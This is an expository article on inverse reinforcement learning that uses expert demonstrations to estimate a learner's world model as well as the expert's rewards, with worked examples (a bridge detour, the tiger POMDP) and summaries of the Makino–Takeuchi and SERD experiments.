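# Using expert demonstrations to correct a learner's world model

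## What an expert's surprising choice can tell a learner

In learning from demonstration, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a task by observing someone who already does it well, such as a driver, a clinician or a helicopter pilot. The demonstration is a record of the situations that person met and the actions they took. Most methods use this record to copy the behaviour or to work out what the demonstrator wants, but a smaller group uses it to learn how the world responds to actions. When a competent person does something that looks like a mistake, the learner's model of the world may be wrong. If so, the demonstration contains information for correcting it.

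In *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments*, Makino and Takeuchi (2012) made an early case for using expert demonstrations to correct a learner's world model. They argued that an expert's actions depend on what the expert knows about the environment, so a demonstration contains more information than the environment's reactions alone. They knew of no earlier study that had used an expert's choices to estimate anything except the reward.

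### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, a model of someone who makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. At each step the world is in some state s, the decision maker takes an action a, and the world moves to a next state s′. The dynamics, which many papers call the transition model, are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, written T(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function R(s, a) expresses the decision maker's goals as a number for each state and action, with penalties as negative numbers. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

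A learner usually has a world model rather than the true dynamics. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term loosely defined, since researchers apply it to video generators and learned simulators as well as to predictive models of dynamics. The narrower sense that matters for demonstrations is the learner's own estimate of the dynamics and, where states are hidden, of how those states produce observations.

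Since rewards arrive over time, the worth of an action depends on what it leads to. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward of taking action a now and acting well afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states, V(s′) is the value of acting well from state s′ onward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The equation adds the reward to a term that depends on the dynamics, so an action can have a low value because it is unpleasant in itself or because it tends to lead somewhere bad, and one cannot tell which from the total alone.

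People do not always take the action with the highest value, or at least do not appear to. The standard way to allow for this is to assume a softmax expert, who picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions available in the state. The number β sets how strongly the expert favors higher-valued actions. At β = 0, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the expert takes the best action almost every time, and mistakes that lose a lot of value become much rarer than those that lose little. The logarithm of the odds of one action over another equals β times the difference in their values. Only differences in value matter, so adding 100 points to every action's value doesn't change the probabilities.

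The randomness in a softmax expert's choices has two common explanations. Economists suppose that the expert always picks the best option but has momentary preferences that an observer cannot see. Machine learning researchers suppose that the expert gets a bonus for keeping its behaviour varied. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with suitable scaling both explanations produce the same action values and the same policy, so no record of states and actions can show which is correct. An odd choice is therefore not necessarily a mistake, because the expert may have had a reason that the observer missed.

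### Inferring the reward with the dynamics held fixed

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and looks for a good policy. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), posed the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) specifies that the learner infers the reward "given the dynamics of the system", a condition that most later work has kept. The formal definition in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also starts from a decision process that is complete except for its reward.

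For some problems the condition is easy to meet. Route choice is one example, because a driver who turns onto a street ends up on that street. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the economic and machine-learning literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe what they believe to be the largest published application, in which researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved global route quality by 16 to 24%. They attribute the success of another application, in Shanghai, partly to the deterministic transitions of road networks.

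Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* that demonstrations mostly show desirable actions in desirable states, which makes them a poor sample for estimating the dynamics, and that errors in the dynamics then distort the estimated reward. This happens because a learner that holds a mistaken world model fixed can adjust only its estimate of the reward, so it attributes every surprising choice to the expert's preferences.

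### Choice evidence and transition evidence

The alternative is to let the demonstration bear on the dynamics too. Suppose the record runs s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Its probability is a product in which two kinds of factor alternate: the expert chooses an action, then the world responds. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which Herman and colleagues write in essentially this form:

log P(record) = log P(s₀) + Σ log P(aₜ | sₜ) + Σ log T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

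The last sum is the transition evidence, the information about the dynamics in the observed outcomes of actions. The middle sum is the choice evidence, the information in which actions the expert chose. Makino and Takeuchi derive the same split for hidden states, with one factor for the expert's actions given the observations so far and another for the observations given the actions.

Each term in the transition evidence concerns a single action that the expert took. If the expert never took action b in state s, T(s′ | s, b) does not appear in that sum, so the observed outcomes don't constrain it. The usual estimate of a transition probability is the number of times the action led to a given next state, divided by the number of times the action was taken. For an untried action, this is zero divided by zero. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes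 the usual fix, which is to add a small constant to every count. With two possible next states and no observations, this gives an estimate of one half for any constant, regardless of the true probability.

An expert's choices give the learner evidence even about actions nobody has tried. The denominator of the softmax formula includes every available action, so the probability of the expert's choice depends on the values of the actions the expert passed over, and those values depend on where the learner thinks the actions lead. Benac and colleagues illustrate this with a two-state process. In the first state, the expert takes action a₁ and reaches the goal, and nobody ever tries a₂. If the expert is near-optimal, a₁ must be more likely than a₂ to reach the goal. This gives only an upper bound on a₂'s chance of reaching the goal, and it assumes the two actions have the same immediate reward,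 but counting observed transitions would give no information about a₂.

Expert demonstrations tend to have low coverage, meaning that they contain a small share of the possible states or state-action pairs, because a good demonstrator avoids bad actions. Benac and colleagues treat these gaps as information, because an action's absence from an expert's record is a reason to think the action is poor.

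A standard procedure in economics discards this information. Rawat and Rust describe a two-step estimator that first estimates the dynamics from observed transitions and then fits the reward to the choices alone, using what econometricians call a partial likelihood. The choices therefore don't affect the estimated dynamics. Maximising the full likelihood, with the same dynamics in its transition and choice terms, allows the choices to change that estimate.

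### The bridge and the detour

In a small example, an expert who knows the area wants to reach a goal worth 10 points and can take a bridge or a detour. The bridge takes 2 points off the score, and the detour takes off 6 but always reaches the goal. If the bridge fails, the trip ends and the expert still loses the 2 points without earning the 10. The example uses β = 1 and no discounting. The learner has never seen anyone cross the bridge and is fairly sure that it is safe, but the expert takes the detour.

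If the bridge is safe and the expert has no special tastes, the bridge is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and the detour 10 − 6 = 4. The expert would then take the detour with probability exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(8)) ≈ 0.018, or about once in 56 trips.

Now suppose the bridge fails 60% of the time. Crossing it yields 10 points with probability 0.4, for an expected 4 points, so after the 2-point penalty the bridge is worth 2. The detour is still worth 4, so the probability that the expert takes it rises to exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(2)), or 0.88. A third possibility is that the bridge is perfectly safe but the expert dislikes it by 6 points, perhaps from a fear of heights. The bridge is then worth 8 − 6 = 2 to the expert, and the probability of the detour is again 0.88.

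Suppose the learner's prior probabilities for the three hypotheses are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the observed choice under that hypothesis, which gives 0.016, 0.044 and 0.044, and then rescales the results to sum to one.

| Hypothesis | Value of bridge to expert | Value of detour | Probability of detour | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
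| Bridge safe, no special tastes | 8 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Bridge fails 60% of the time | 2 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Bridge safe, expert dislikes it by 6 points | 2 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.42 |

This is the procedure that Ramachandran and Amir introduced for rewards, with a hypothesis about the dynamics added to the list. The learner's beliefs change only because of evidence from the expert's choice. The only transition evidence is that the detour reached the goal, which has a probability of 1 under all three hypotheses, so a learner that only counted outcomes would not change its beliefs.

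The learner is now much less confident in its original picture but doesn't know which part of it to change. The weak bridge and the dislike were equally likely before the expert's choice and remain so after it. If the learner had begun by thinking a weak bridge four times as likely as a dislike, it would still think so, because the choice multiplies both by the same 0.88. Mixtures of the two are also possible. A failure probability f takes 10f points off the value of the bridge, and a dislike of d points takes off d, so any mixture with 10f + d = 6 fits equally well, such as a 30% chance of failure and a dislike of 3 points.

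*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same problem from the opposite side. Reward and dynamics play complementary roles in the value of an action, so a learner cannot tell a truly high reward from falsely optimistic dynamics without some further constraint. Economists have long known a version of this problem. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) states the standard result that choice data cannot identify a person's beliefs unless one assumes that the person's utilities do not depend on the state.

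The route the learner should take depends on how it explains the expert's choice. Suppose it has the same goal as the expert, faces the same penalties and has no preference about bridges. Using the posteriors in the table, it puts the chance of failure at 0.42 × 0.60, or about 25%, so crossing is worth roughly 5.5 points and it should still take the bridge. If it also knows that the expert has no special tastes, the third row drops out and the probability of a weak bridge rises to 0.73. Crossing is then worth only 3.6, and the learner should follow the expert round the detour. A conventional inverse reinforcement learner takes its world model as given, so it drops the second row instead. It concludes with probability 0.73 that the expert dislikes bridges and still values the crossing at 8, which is a serious overestimate if the bridge is weak.

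The strength of all these conclusions depends on β. At β = 0.5, the detour has a probability of 0.12 even if the bridge is safe and the expert has no special preferences, and the learner's posterior on that original view is still 0.59. At β = 2, the same choice would have a probability of only 1 in 3,000 under that view, and the learner would favor almost any other explanation. A learner that overestimates the expert's consistency will therefore revise its world model in response to a random choice.

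### The expert may be the one who is wrong

A fourth hypothesis is that the bridge is safe and the expert has no special tastes, but wrongly believes that the bridge fails 60% of the time. People choose by the values they expect, so this expert also expects the bridge to be worth 2 and the detour 4, and takes the detour with probability 0.88. If the learner gives this hypothesis a prior of 0.05, taken from the 0.90 on its original picture, the posteriors become 0.10 for the original picture and 0.30 for each of the other three hypotheses. The probability that the bridge really is weak falls from 0.42 to 0.30.

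Strictly, the expert's choices depend on the subjective dynamics, which are the dynamics the expert believes in and may differ from the true ones. Herman and colleagues give the two separate parameters. In their likelihood, the expert's policy depends on the believed dynamics, and the observed transitions depend on the real ones. Choices on their own are therefore evidence about the expert's beliefs, and a conclusion about the bridge itself needs a further premise.

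Real experts can hold mistaken beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. The researchers could reasonably treat the server's reward as known (winning the game), so they could infer players' beliefs from where they chose to serve. They argue that distorted beliefs explain the players' suboptimal play. Some methods aim to recover such mistaken beliefs. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* (2023), an earlier version of the work by Benac and colleagues, contrasts these methods with its own aim of using near-optimal behaviour to estimate the true dynamics of actions that lack data.

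The competence assumption rules out the fourth hypothesis. Under this assumption, the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics are accurate, and its actions are near-optimal given those beliefs. Evidence about the expert's beliefs is then also evidence about the world, and β is high enough for a surprising choice to be informative. Makino and Takeuchi explicitly assume an expert who knows the true parameters of the environment and follows a softmax policy computed from them. Benac and colleagues assume demonstrations that are near-optimal under the true dynamics. Economists call the assumption of accurate beliefs rational expectations. Rawat and Rust regard it as a strong assumption that is still implicit in methods without an explicit model of the dynamics.

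The learner has to justify the competence assumption from what it knows about the demonstrator, because a mistaken expert and a well-informed one would take the same detour with the same probability. Even with this assumption, the learner can't tell why the expert avoided the bridge. Ruling out a mistaken expert returns the learner to a probability of 0.42 that the bridge is weak and 0.42 that the expert dislikes it. To distinguish between these explanations, the learner needs independent evidence of what the expert wants.

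## Learning a hidden-state model from an expert's choices: the tiger problem

Makino and Takeuchi worked on problems in which part of the situation is hidden from both the expert and the learner, unlike the bridge example, where everyone could see where the traveller was. One motivating case was the dialogue system, which has to work out what users want from what they say. Modelling these users takes specialists a lot of work, such as annotating recorded conversations. The method also applies when the state is visible, but Makino and Takeuchi expected it to help most when the state is hidden, because hidden states are hard to learn about from the environment's responses alone.

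### Hidden states and beliefs

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the decision maker never sees the state s. Instead, it receives an observation z after each action. The observation model O(z | s′, a) gives the probability of z when action a has led to state s′. A learner can be wrong about these probabilities as well as about the transitions.

Different states can produce the same observation. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) notes that an agent therefore cannot rely on its current observation alone to predict the future or choose the best action. It needs a belief b, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and it revises this belief by Bayes' rule after every step:

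b′(s′) ∝ O(z | s′, a) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum over possible current states gives the probability of each next state after the action. Multiplying by the observation probability then gives more weight to the states that make z likely. The symbol ∝ means the results still need rescaling so that they add up to one. The belief contains everything in the history that matters for the next decision, so action values can be written as Q(b, a), and a softmax expert chooses actions by the same formula as before.

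### How long to listen

The tiger problem is a well-known test case in which the one hidden fact is which of two doors has a tiger behind it. The agent earns 10 points for opening the other door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen first, which loses it 1 point. It then hears the tiger on the left or the right, but sometimes on the wrong side.

Suppose hearing is correct 85% of the time and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. After one growl from the left, the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second growl from the left raises the belief to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, which makes opening the right-hand door worth +6.7. If the second growl comes from the right instead, the belief returns to 0.5. If hearing is 99% reliable, a single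 growl makes opening the opposite door worth +8.9.

An expert who knows how reliable hearing is will therefore listen longer when it is poor, so an observer can infer the reliability from how long the expert listens. In a single round that ends when a door opens, with β = 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9, an expert with 85% reliability who has heard one growl opens the opposite door with probability 0.04 and almost always listens again. At 99% reliability, the expert opens it with probability 0.57 and listens again with probability 0.43. Opening the door after one growl is therefore stronger evidence about reliability than listening again, because opening is about 14 times as likely at 99% as at 85%, whereas listening again is only 2.2 times as likely at 85% as at 99%.

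The learner can also estimate reliability from the growls themselves, by counting how often two growls in the same round agree. They agree with probability 0.745 at 85% reliability and 0.98 at 99%. This is the hidden-state version of the transition evidence in the previous section. It requires no assumption about the listener, so it would be available even if the listener acted at random.

A greater fear of the tiger could also make the expert listen longer. If hearing were 99% reliable but the penalty for meeting the tiger were 1,640 points, opening a door after one growl would again be worth −6.5. How often the growls agree helps to separate these explanations, because it depends on how reliable hearing is and not on the penalty. Knowing in advance roughly how large the penalty is also helps.

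### Two algorithms

To judge a candidate model, the learner first runs a planner, a program that computes action values for a given POMDP, and converts the values into softmax choice probabilities. It then replays the demonstration, which it can do because it has the same observations as the expert. After each recorded action and observation, it updates the belief the expert would have held if the candidate were true and looks up the probability of the expert's next action at that belief. The product of these probabilities is the choice evidence. The learner multiplies this by the probability of the recorded observations and by the candidate's prior probability to get a score proportional to the posterior.

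Makino and Takeuchi's simpler algorithm searches for the candidate model with the highest score. It uses COBYLA, a general-purpose optimiser that requires only the scores, not their gradients, and it runs the planner again for each candidate. Because the search is local, it may stop at a model that scores higher than similar models but not highest overall. Even so, they found its solutions reasonably good and the calculation quick.

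The other algorithm draws a collection of plausible models by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts from some model and draws a sequence of hidden states that fits both this model and the record. It then goes through the unknown parameters in random order and proposes a new value for each, drawn from the distribution implied by the prior, the observations and the hidden sequence. Makino and Takeuchi run the planner on the proposed model to compute p′, the probability of the expert's actions under it. The sampler accepts the proposal with probability min(1, p′/p), where p is the probability of those actions under the current model. It therefore always accepts a model that makes the expert's actions more likely, and accepts one that makes them half as likely half the time. A standard sampler for observations alone would adopt every new value.

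This division of labour is clearest for the penalty for opening the tiger's door. The growls contain no information about the penalty, so its proposed values are drawn directly from the prior, and only the expert's choices can provide evidence for one value over another.

The sampler outputs a set of models rather than one, so planning must also account for uncertainty about which model is correct. Makino and Takeuchi treat the identity of the correct model as another hidden state that never changes. A standard planner can then produce a single policy for the whole set, and an agent following that policy can update its belief about which model is correct as it acts.

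### Why rewards alone are easier

When only the rewards are unknown, the learner can compute the expert's beliefs once and reuse them, and the probability of the observations is constant. The value of a fixed policy is also linear in the rewards. In the tiger problem, opening a door that is safe with probability q is worth 10q − c(1 − q), where c is the penalty for meeting the tiger, so each extra point of penalty lowers the value by 1 − q. The reliability of hearing, r, affects the value through q, which equals r after one growl and r² / (r² + (1 − r)²) after two that agree. Changing r therefore changes both the best policy and every belief in the record. These changes make gradients hard to compute, so Makino and Takeuchi avoided using them. Herman and colleagues later derived gradients for the case where the states are visible.

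Each candidate also poses a new planning problem. Rawat and Rust explain that dividing each of d continuous state variables into N points produces N^d states, so the problem grows exponentially with d. A belief over n hidden states has n − 1 independent probabilities, so it has one dimension for two hidden states and 191 for 192. Planners such as SARSOP, which Makino and Takeuchi used, avoid a full grid by concentrating on the beliefs that good behaviour can reach. Even so, finding a solution within a given error is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

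### The tiger experiment

Makino and Takeuchi left four parameters unknown: the probability that the tiger is on the left, the reliability of hearing when it is on the left, the reliability when it is on the right, and the reward for meeting it. The true values were 0.6, 0.85, 0.85 and −100. The priors peaked at 0.5, 0.67, 0.67 and −50, so the learner initially underestimated the reliability of its hearing and the penalty for meeting the tiger. They generated 100 demonstrations from softmax experts with β = 0.3. Each demonstration lasted 100 steps and contained about 22 rounds.

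They compared their algorithms with the standard sampler and with expectation-maximisation (EM), a common method for fitting models with hidden states. These two use only transition evidence. The table gives the root-mean-square error of each estimate and the average reward that the resulting policies earned over 100,000 simulated steps in the true environment.

| | Sampler, observations only | EM, observations only | Sampler with expert's choices | Search with expert's choices |
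|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error: tiger's position | 0.143 | 0.091 | 0.057 | 0.059 |
| Error: hearing, tiger on left | 0.189 | 0.145 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| Error: hearing, tiger on right | 0.241 | 0.170 | 0.057 | 0.061 |
| Error: reward for meeting tiger | none available | none available | 19.4 | 22.3 |
| Average reward per step | −8.58 | −0.13 | 1.04 | 1.09 |

Using the expert's choices reduced the error in the hearing estimates by 64% to 76%. With observations alone, 100 steps were too few to move the estimates far from the prior. The difference in reward was even larger. Both of Makino and Takeuchi's algorithms came close to the reward of 1.15 per step that an expert policy with the true parameters earned in their simulation, while the other methods occasionally produced very bad policies that lowered their averages.

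The rewards test the estimated dynamics less directly than the errors do. A learner can't infer the tiger's penalty from observations, and the prior for that penalty was centred on half its true size, so some of the bad policies may have come from underestimating the penalty rather than from misjudging the tiger's growls.

The experiment estimated a reward and the dynamics together, which was impossible from the single choice in the bridge example. It helped that the learner already knew the prize, the penalty for listening, the discount factor and β, and that it had many choices as well as the growls to learn from. The reward for meeting the tiger was still hard to estimate, and both algorithms' estimates were on average 14 to 18 points too close to zero. Makino and Takeuchi treated β as known for simplicity. An unknown β would amount to an unknown scale for the rewards, because doubling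 every reward has the same effect on a softmax expert's choices as doubling β.

The simulated experts also satisfied the competence assumption exactly, because Makino and Takeuchi computed the experts' policies from the true parameters and then interpreted the demonstrations with the same softmax rule. The improvement is therefore what the learner can gain when the assumption holds exactly. If a human expert misjudged the growls or always listened three times out of habit, the same calculation could make the estimates worse.

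### A ticket-selling dialogue

The second experiment was closer to the intended application. A user asks for a ticket between two places through an unreliable speech recogniser, and the program has to repeat the order correctly and issue the ticket. The program can say one of nine words, wait, or issue a ticket, which makes 11 actions. The recogniser has 13 possible outputs, including silence. There are 32 hidden states for each of six routes, or 192 in all.

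Of the fifteen unknown parameters, four described users' route preferences, nine their ways of talking, and two recognition errors. As in the tiger problem, an expert's behaviour is informative because a program whose model includes a high rate of recognition errors has more reason to check an order before issuing a ticket.

Makino and Takeuchi generated 12 demonstrations of 300 steps, each containing about 27 conversations, from softmax experts with β = 0.4. The sampler required too much computation to run, so they tested only the search. Its policies earned significantly more reward than those based on observations alone, but less than the expert's.

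The authors suspected that the planner was at fault. They gave it 40 seconds of computing time for each candidate but 600 seconds for the expert's policy, so the learner was using rough plans to explain the choices of an expert who had planned well. Makino, Shiro and Aihara (2014), in *Efficient Model-Parameter Inverse Reinforcement Learning Program with Parametric Modeling*, explain why rough planning disrupts a search. Many planners involve randomness and have to stop before they converge, so two almost identical candidates can get quite different scores.

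Their software, LUKE, uses a different kind of planner that also supplies gradients. On the same tiger test, it cut computing time from 2.55 seconds to 0.34 seconds, and the average reward rose slightly, from 1.074 to 1.084. Reusing the previous candidate's solution as a starting point made the program slower. They attributed this to the small size of the problem and left larger problems for later work.

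### Hidden states in later work

The closest counterpart with human demonstrators is a driving study. Schmitt, Bieg and colleagues (2017), in *I See What You See*, recorded 17 drivers on a public motorway while the drivers typed digits shown on a screen in the car. A driver who looks away gradually loses track of the car's position, so deciding to look back at the road resembles deciding to listen again. The researchers could not record what the drivers perceived, so they inferred how precise that perception was from the drivers' steering and glances, using the gradient approach of Herman and colleagues.

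Estimating perception and rewards together improved the predicted distribution of glance durations. Its divergence from the observed distribution was 0.25, compared with 0.55 for a model with a guessed level of perceptual noise. Predictions of the car's movement did not improve significantly. Schmitt and colleagues also faced an ambiguity that the tiger experiment avoided by fixing β. While a driver watches the road, imprecise steering can come from noisy perception or from randomness in the choice of action. Data from these periods could not separate the two causes, but glances at the displays could, because uncertainty about the car's position changes during a glance while the randomness of the steering does not.

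Neuroscientists use a related method to study animals. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) infers an animal's rewards and internal model from its actions, and allows that model to be wrong. In the tiger problem, it would estimate how reliable the animal thinks its hearing is. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends the approach to continuous tasks and averages over the sensory observations that the researcher cannot see. Makino and Takeuchi's learner, by contrast, needs a record of the expert's observations.

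Some later work avoids the heavy computation of planning by estimating only the decision maker's rewards, not how reliable its observations are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) does this for stopping problems, in which someone gathers evidence and then commits to a decision, such as listening until it is safe enough to open a door. Its algorithms require neither the observation probabilities nor a POMDP planner.

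*Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chang, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) estimated both the rewards and the hidden dynamics behind real decisions to replace bus engines. Including the engine's hidden condition, rather than only its visible mileage, raised the log-likelihood of the data from −4,495 to −3,819. In the fitted model, engines in poor condition cost more to maintain and covered fewer miles.

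Like the two-step estimator in economics, their procedure estimates the dynamics without using the replacement decisions. Chang and colleagues prove that if the number of hidden states and the initial belief are known, the hidden dynamics are generally identifiable from observations, meaning that unlimited data would determine them uniquely. Under those conditions, an expert's choices are most useful for estimating the dynamics when the record is short, as it was in the tiger experiment, or when the expert rarely tries some actions.

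## Estimating rewards and dynamics together: navigation over forest and open ground

Chang and colleagues did not use the bus-engine decisions to estimate the dynamics. Herman and colleagues did use the expert's decisions for this, in a method they call SERD, for simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics. They designed it for a learner that is given neither the expert's rewards nor the dynamics and must estimate both from demonstrations alone, without trying actions itself or using a simulator. Every state is visible, so the learner does not need to track beliefs about hidden states.

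In his dissertation, *Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics in Inverse Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Herman (2020) gives a household example. Someone shows a new robot how to carry things to the couch, and always steers it around the carpet because the carpet slows it down. If the robot assumes it moves equally fast everywhere, it will conclude that people want it to stay close to the walls and windows. It would then stay close to them even in a room with no carpet.

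Earlier work by Phatak and colleagues had estimated dynamics from demonstrations when the reward was known, and Golub and colleagues (2013) had done the same for a person's beliefs about the dynamics. Herman and colleagues thought they were the first to treat both the reward and the dynamics as unknown. Makino and Takeuchi had already estimated the tiger's penalty along with the dynamics, but the rest of their reward function was known. SERD treats the whole reward function as unknown and provides a gradient for fitting it.

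### Three unknowns

The learner has to estimate the reward function, the expert's subjective dynamics and the true dynamics. Herman and colleagues give each its own parameters, which are written here as θ_R, θ_E and θ_T. The reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state or action such as the brightness of the ground, so θ_R is a list of weights. Apart from the starting state, which has no parameters, the log-likelihood is again the choice evidence plus the transition evidence:

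L = Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ_R, θ_E) + Σ log T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ; θ_T)

If nothing connects the expert's beliefs about the dynamics (θ_E) to the true dynamics (θ_T), the learner estimates the true dynamics from outcomes alone, as it would by counting. The expert's choices then affect only its estimates of the expert's goals and beliefs. For example, the robot's own model of the carpet would stay the same however often the expert detoured around it.

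Herman and colleagues set θ_E equal to θ_T in their experiments so that the expert's choices could correct the world model. This assumes that the expert's beliefs about the dynamics are accurate, which is one part of the competence assumption. Herman considers this reasonable for an expert who knows the environment well, but warns that it biases the estimates if the expert is mistaken. He also describes weaker ways to link the two sets of dynamics, such as a prior that penalises differences between them, and leaves these to future research.

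### Maximum causal entropy

The learner also needs a model of how the expert chooses actions. Herman and colleagues use maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010 and Bloem and Bambos extended in 2014 to tasks with no fixed end. Many policies would match the demonstrations' average feature totals, such as time spent on roads. Maximum causal entropy selects the most random of these policies because that policy adds the fewest assumptions beyond the averages. "Causal" means that the expert's choice at each step can depend on past events but not on chance outcomes still to come.

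The result is a softmax expert with β = 1. The equation for Q(s, a) is the same as before, except that T now stands for the dynamics the expert believes in and the value of a state is

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

This is slightly more than the value of the best action. Two actions worth 8 and 4 give a V of 8.02, and two actions worth 8 each give 8.69. The difference is the bonus for varied behaviour, which machine learning researchers use to explain random choices. Fixing β at 1 loses no generality here, because the scale of the rewards is unknown.

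Q depends on V and V depends on Q, so the learner uses soft value iteration: it starts with any guess for Q, computes V, uses V to compute a new Q, and repeats. The discount factor γ multiplies V, so each round reduces the largest error in Q to at most γ times its previous size, and the guesses converge to the same solution wherever they start. At γ = 0.99, 459 rounds are enough to bring the largest error below 1% of its starting value.

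### How a choice changes the estimated dynamics

SERD improves its estimates by gradient ascent, which means changing each parameter a little in the direction that makes the demonstrations more probable. The log-probability of a choice is Q(s, a) − V(s), and the derivative of V is the average of the derivatives of Q, weighted by how likely each action is. For any parameter θ of the reward or the expert's dynamics, this gives

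∂ log π(a | s)/∂θ = ∂Q(s, a)/∂θ − Σ π(a′ | s) ∂Q(s, a′)/∂θ

If θ belongs to the dynamics, changing it leaves the immediate reward alone. Differentiating the equation for Q then gives two terms:

∂Q(s, a)/∂θ = γ Σ [∂T(s′ | s, a)/∂θ] V(s′) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Σ π(a′ | s′) ∂Q(s′, a′)/∂θ

The first term is the effect of changing θ on the next move, and it is positive if the change shifts probability towards more valuable next states. The second term adds the effects on later moves. For example, if one parameter controls how reliably the expert can walk east through any patch of forest, raising it can increase the value of an action taken many steps before the expert reaches the forest.

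Gradient ascent therefore raises the estimated chance that the expert's chosen action leads to a valuable state, and lowers it for the actions the expert did not choose, especially those the learner had expected.

In the bridge example, suppose the learner begins with a failure probability f of zero and expects the expert to cross with probability 0.98. The value of the bridge falls by 10f points. When the expert takes the detour, the derivative of the choice's log-probability with respect to f is 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, so raising f by one percentage point would make the detour about 10% more probable. Once f reaches 0.6, the learner expects the expert to cross with probability only 0.12. The derivative has then fallen to 1.2, so the learner has much less reason to raise f further when it sees the same detour.

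The equation for ∂Q/∂θ has unknown derivatives on both sides, because a parameter's effect on a move's value includes its effects on the values of later moves. The learner could solve these linear equations directly, but for large problems Herman and colleagues recommend updating the derivatives repeatedly, and they prove that this converges. Once the soft values have converged, V and π are constants in this calculation. The unknown derivatives on the right-hand side appear only inside an average multiplied by γ, so each round shrinks the errors, as in soft value iteration.

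This can save a lot of computation. A map with 400 cells and five actions has 2,000 state-action pairs. The work for a direct solution grows with the cube of this number and the work for one round with its square, so a round takes roughly a 2,000th of the work. The learner can also start each calculation from the previous answer, since the parameters change only slightly between steps.

### The satellite map

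Herman and colleagues tested SERD on a satellite image divided into a grid of 20 by 20 cells. A simulated expert tries to reach a goal by moving north, south, east or west, or by staying put, which always succeeds. On open ground, a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and goes to the left or right of the intended direction with probability 0.1 each. In forest, a move succeeds with probability 0.3, and each of the four other outcomes has probability 0.175, according to the companion paper *Simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics from noisy expert demonstrations* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016). One of these outcomes is a step backwards, so the expert advances an average of 0.125 cells per attempted move in forest, compared with 0.8 on open ground.

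The reward has two features, the brightness of the cell in the image and whether the cell is the goal. Both have a true weight of 6, and the discount factor is 0.99. Bright cells such as roads therefore give a higher reward, and they are also quick to cross. The expert must choose between a short route through the forest and a longer one over open ground.

The learner knows which cells are forest, but not how moves work there. It has a separate transition model for each of the four directions on each terrain and a shared model for staying put. Each of these nine models has five possible outcomes, giving 45 transition parameters. The learner first estimates these by counting observed moves, with a uniform prior to cover moves missing from the data, and starts the two reward weights at random values between −10 and 10. It then adjusts the dynamics and the weights together.

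Herman and colleagues compared SERD with two methods that infer only the reward. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses the same model of the expert as SERD but keeps the counted dynamics fixed. Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning compares the demonstrations with samples from another policy. No such samples existed, so the researchers generated them from the counted dynamics and a rough imitation of the expert.

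SERD gave the highest probability to new demonstrations from the true expert, followed by causal entropy with fixed dynamics and then relative entropy. It also had the smallest error in the dynamics. The other two methods had similar errors because both relied on the counts. SERD's estimated policy was the closest to the expert's. The researchers then transferred the estimated rewards and dynamics to a second satellite map and computed new policies there. SERD again gave the best predictions. Its advantage in predicting demonstrations was statistically significant on the first map with more than three training demonstrations, and on the second map at least with more than twelve.

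The comparison with fixed dynamics is the most informative because the two methods differ mainly in whether the learner can revise its world model. Relative entropy is also at a disadvantage because it builds on an older maximum entropy method that does not fully account for random outcomes.

Herman explains that the measure of model error averages the errors over states and actions in proportion to how often the expert encounters them, so a mistake about a move the expert rarely makes has little effect. The second map is a better test of such moves, because a policy there may depend on them. However, the score on that map reflects the estimated rewards and dynamics together, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from each.

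### Telling a slow forest from an unpleasant one

An expert who avoids the forest may find it hard to cross or may dislike it. The bridge example has the same ambiguity, but here the learner had much less freedom in how to explain the expert's choices.

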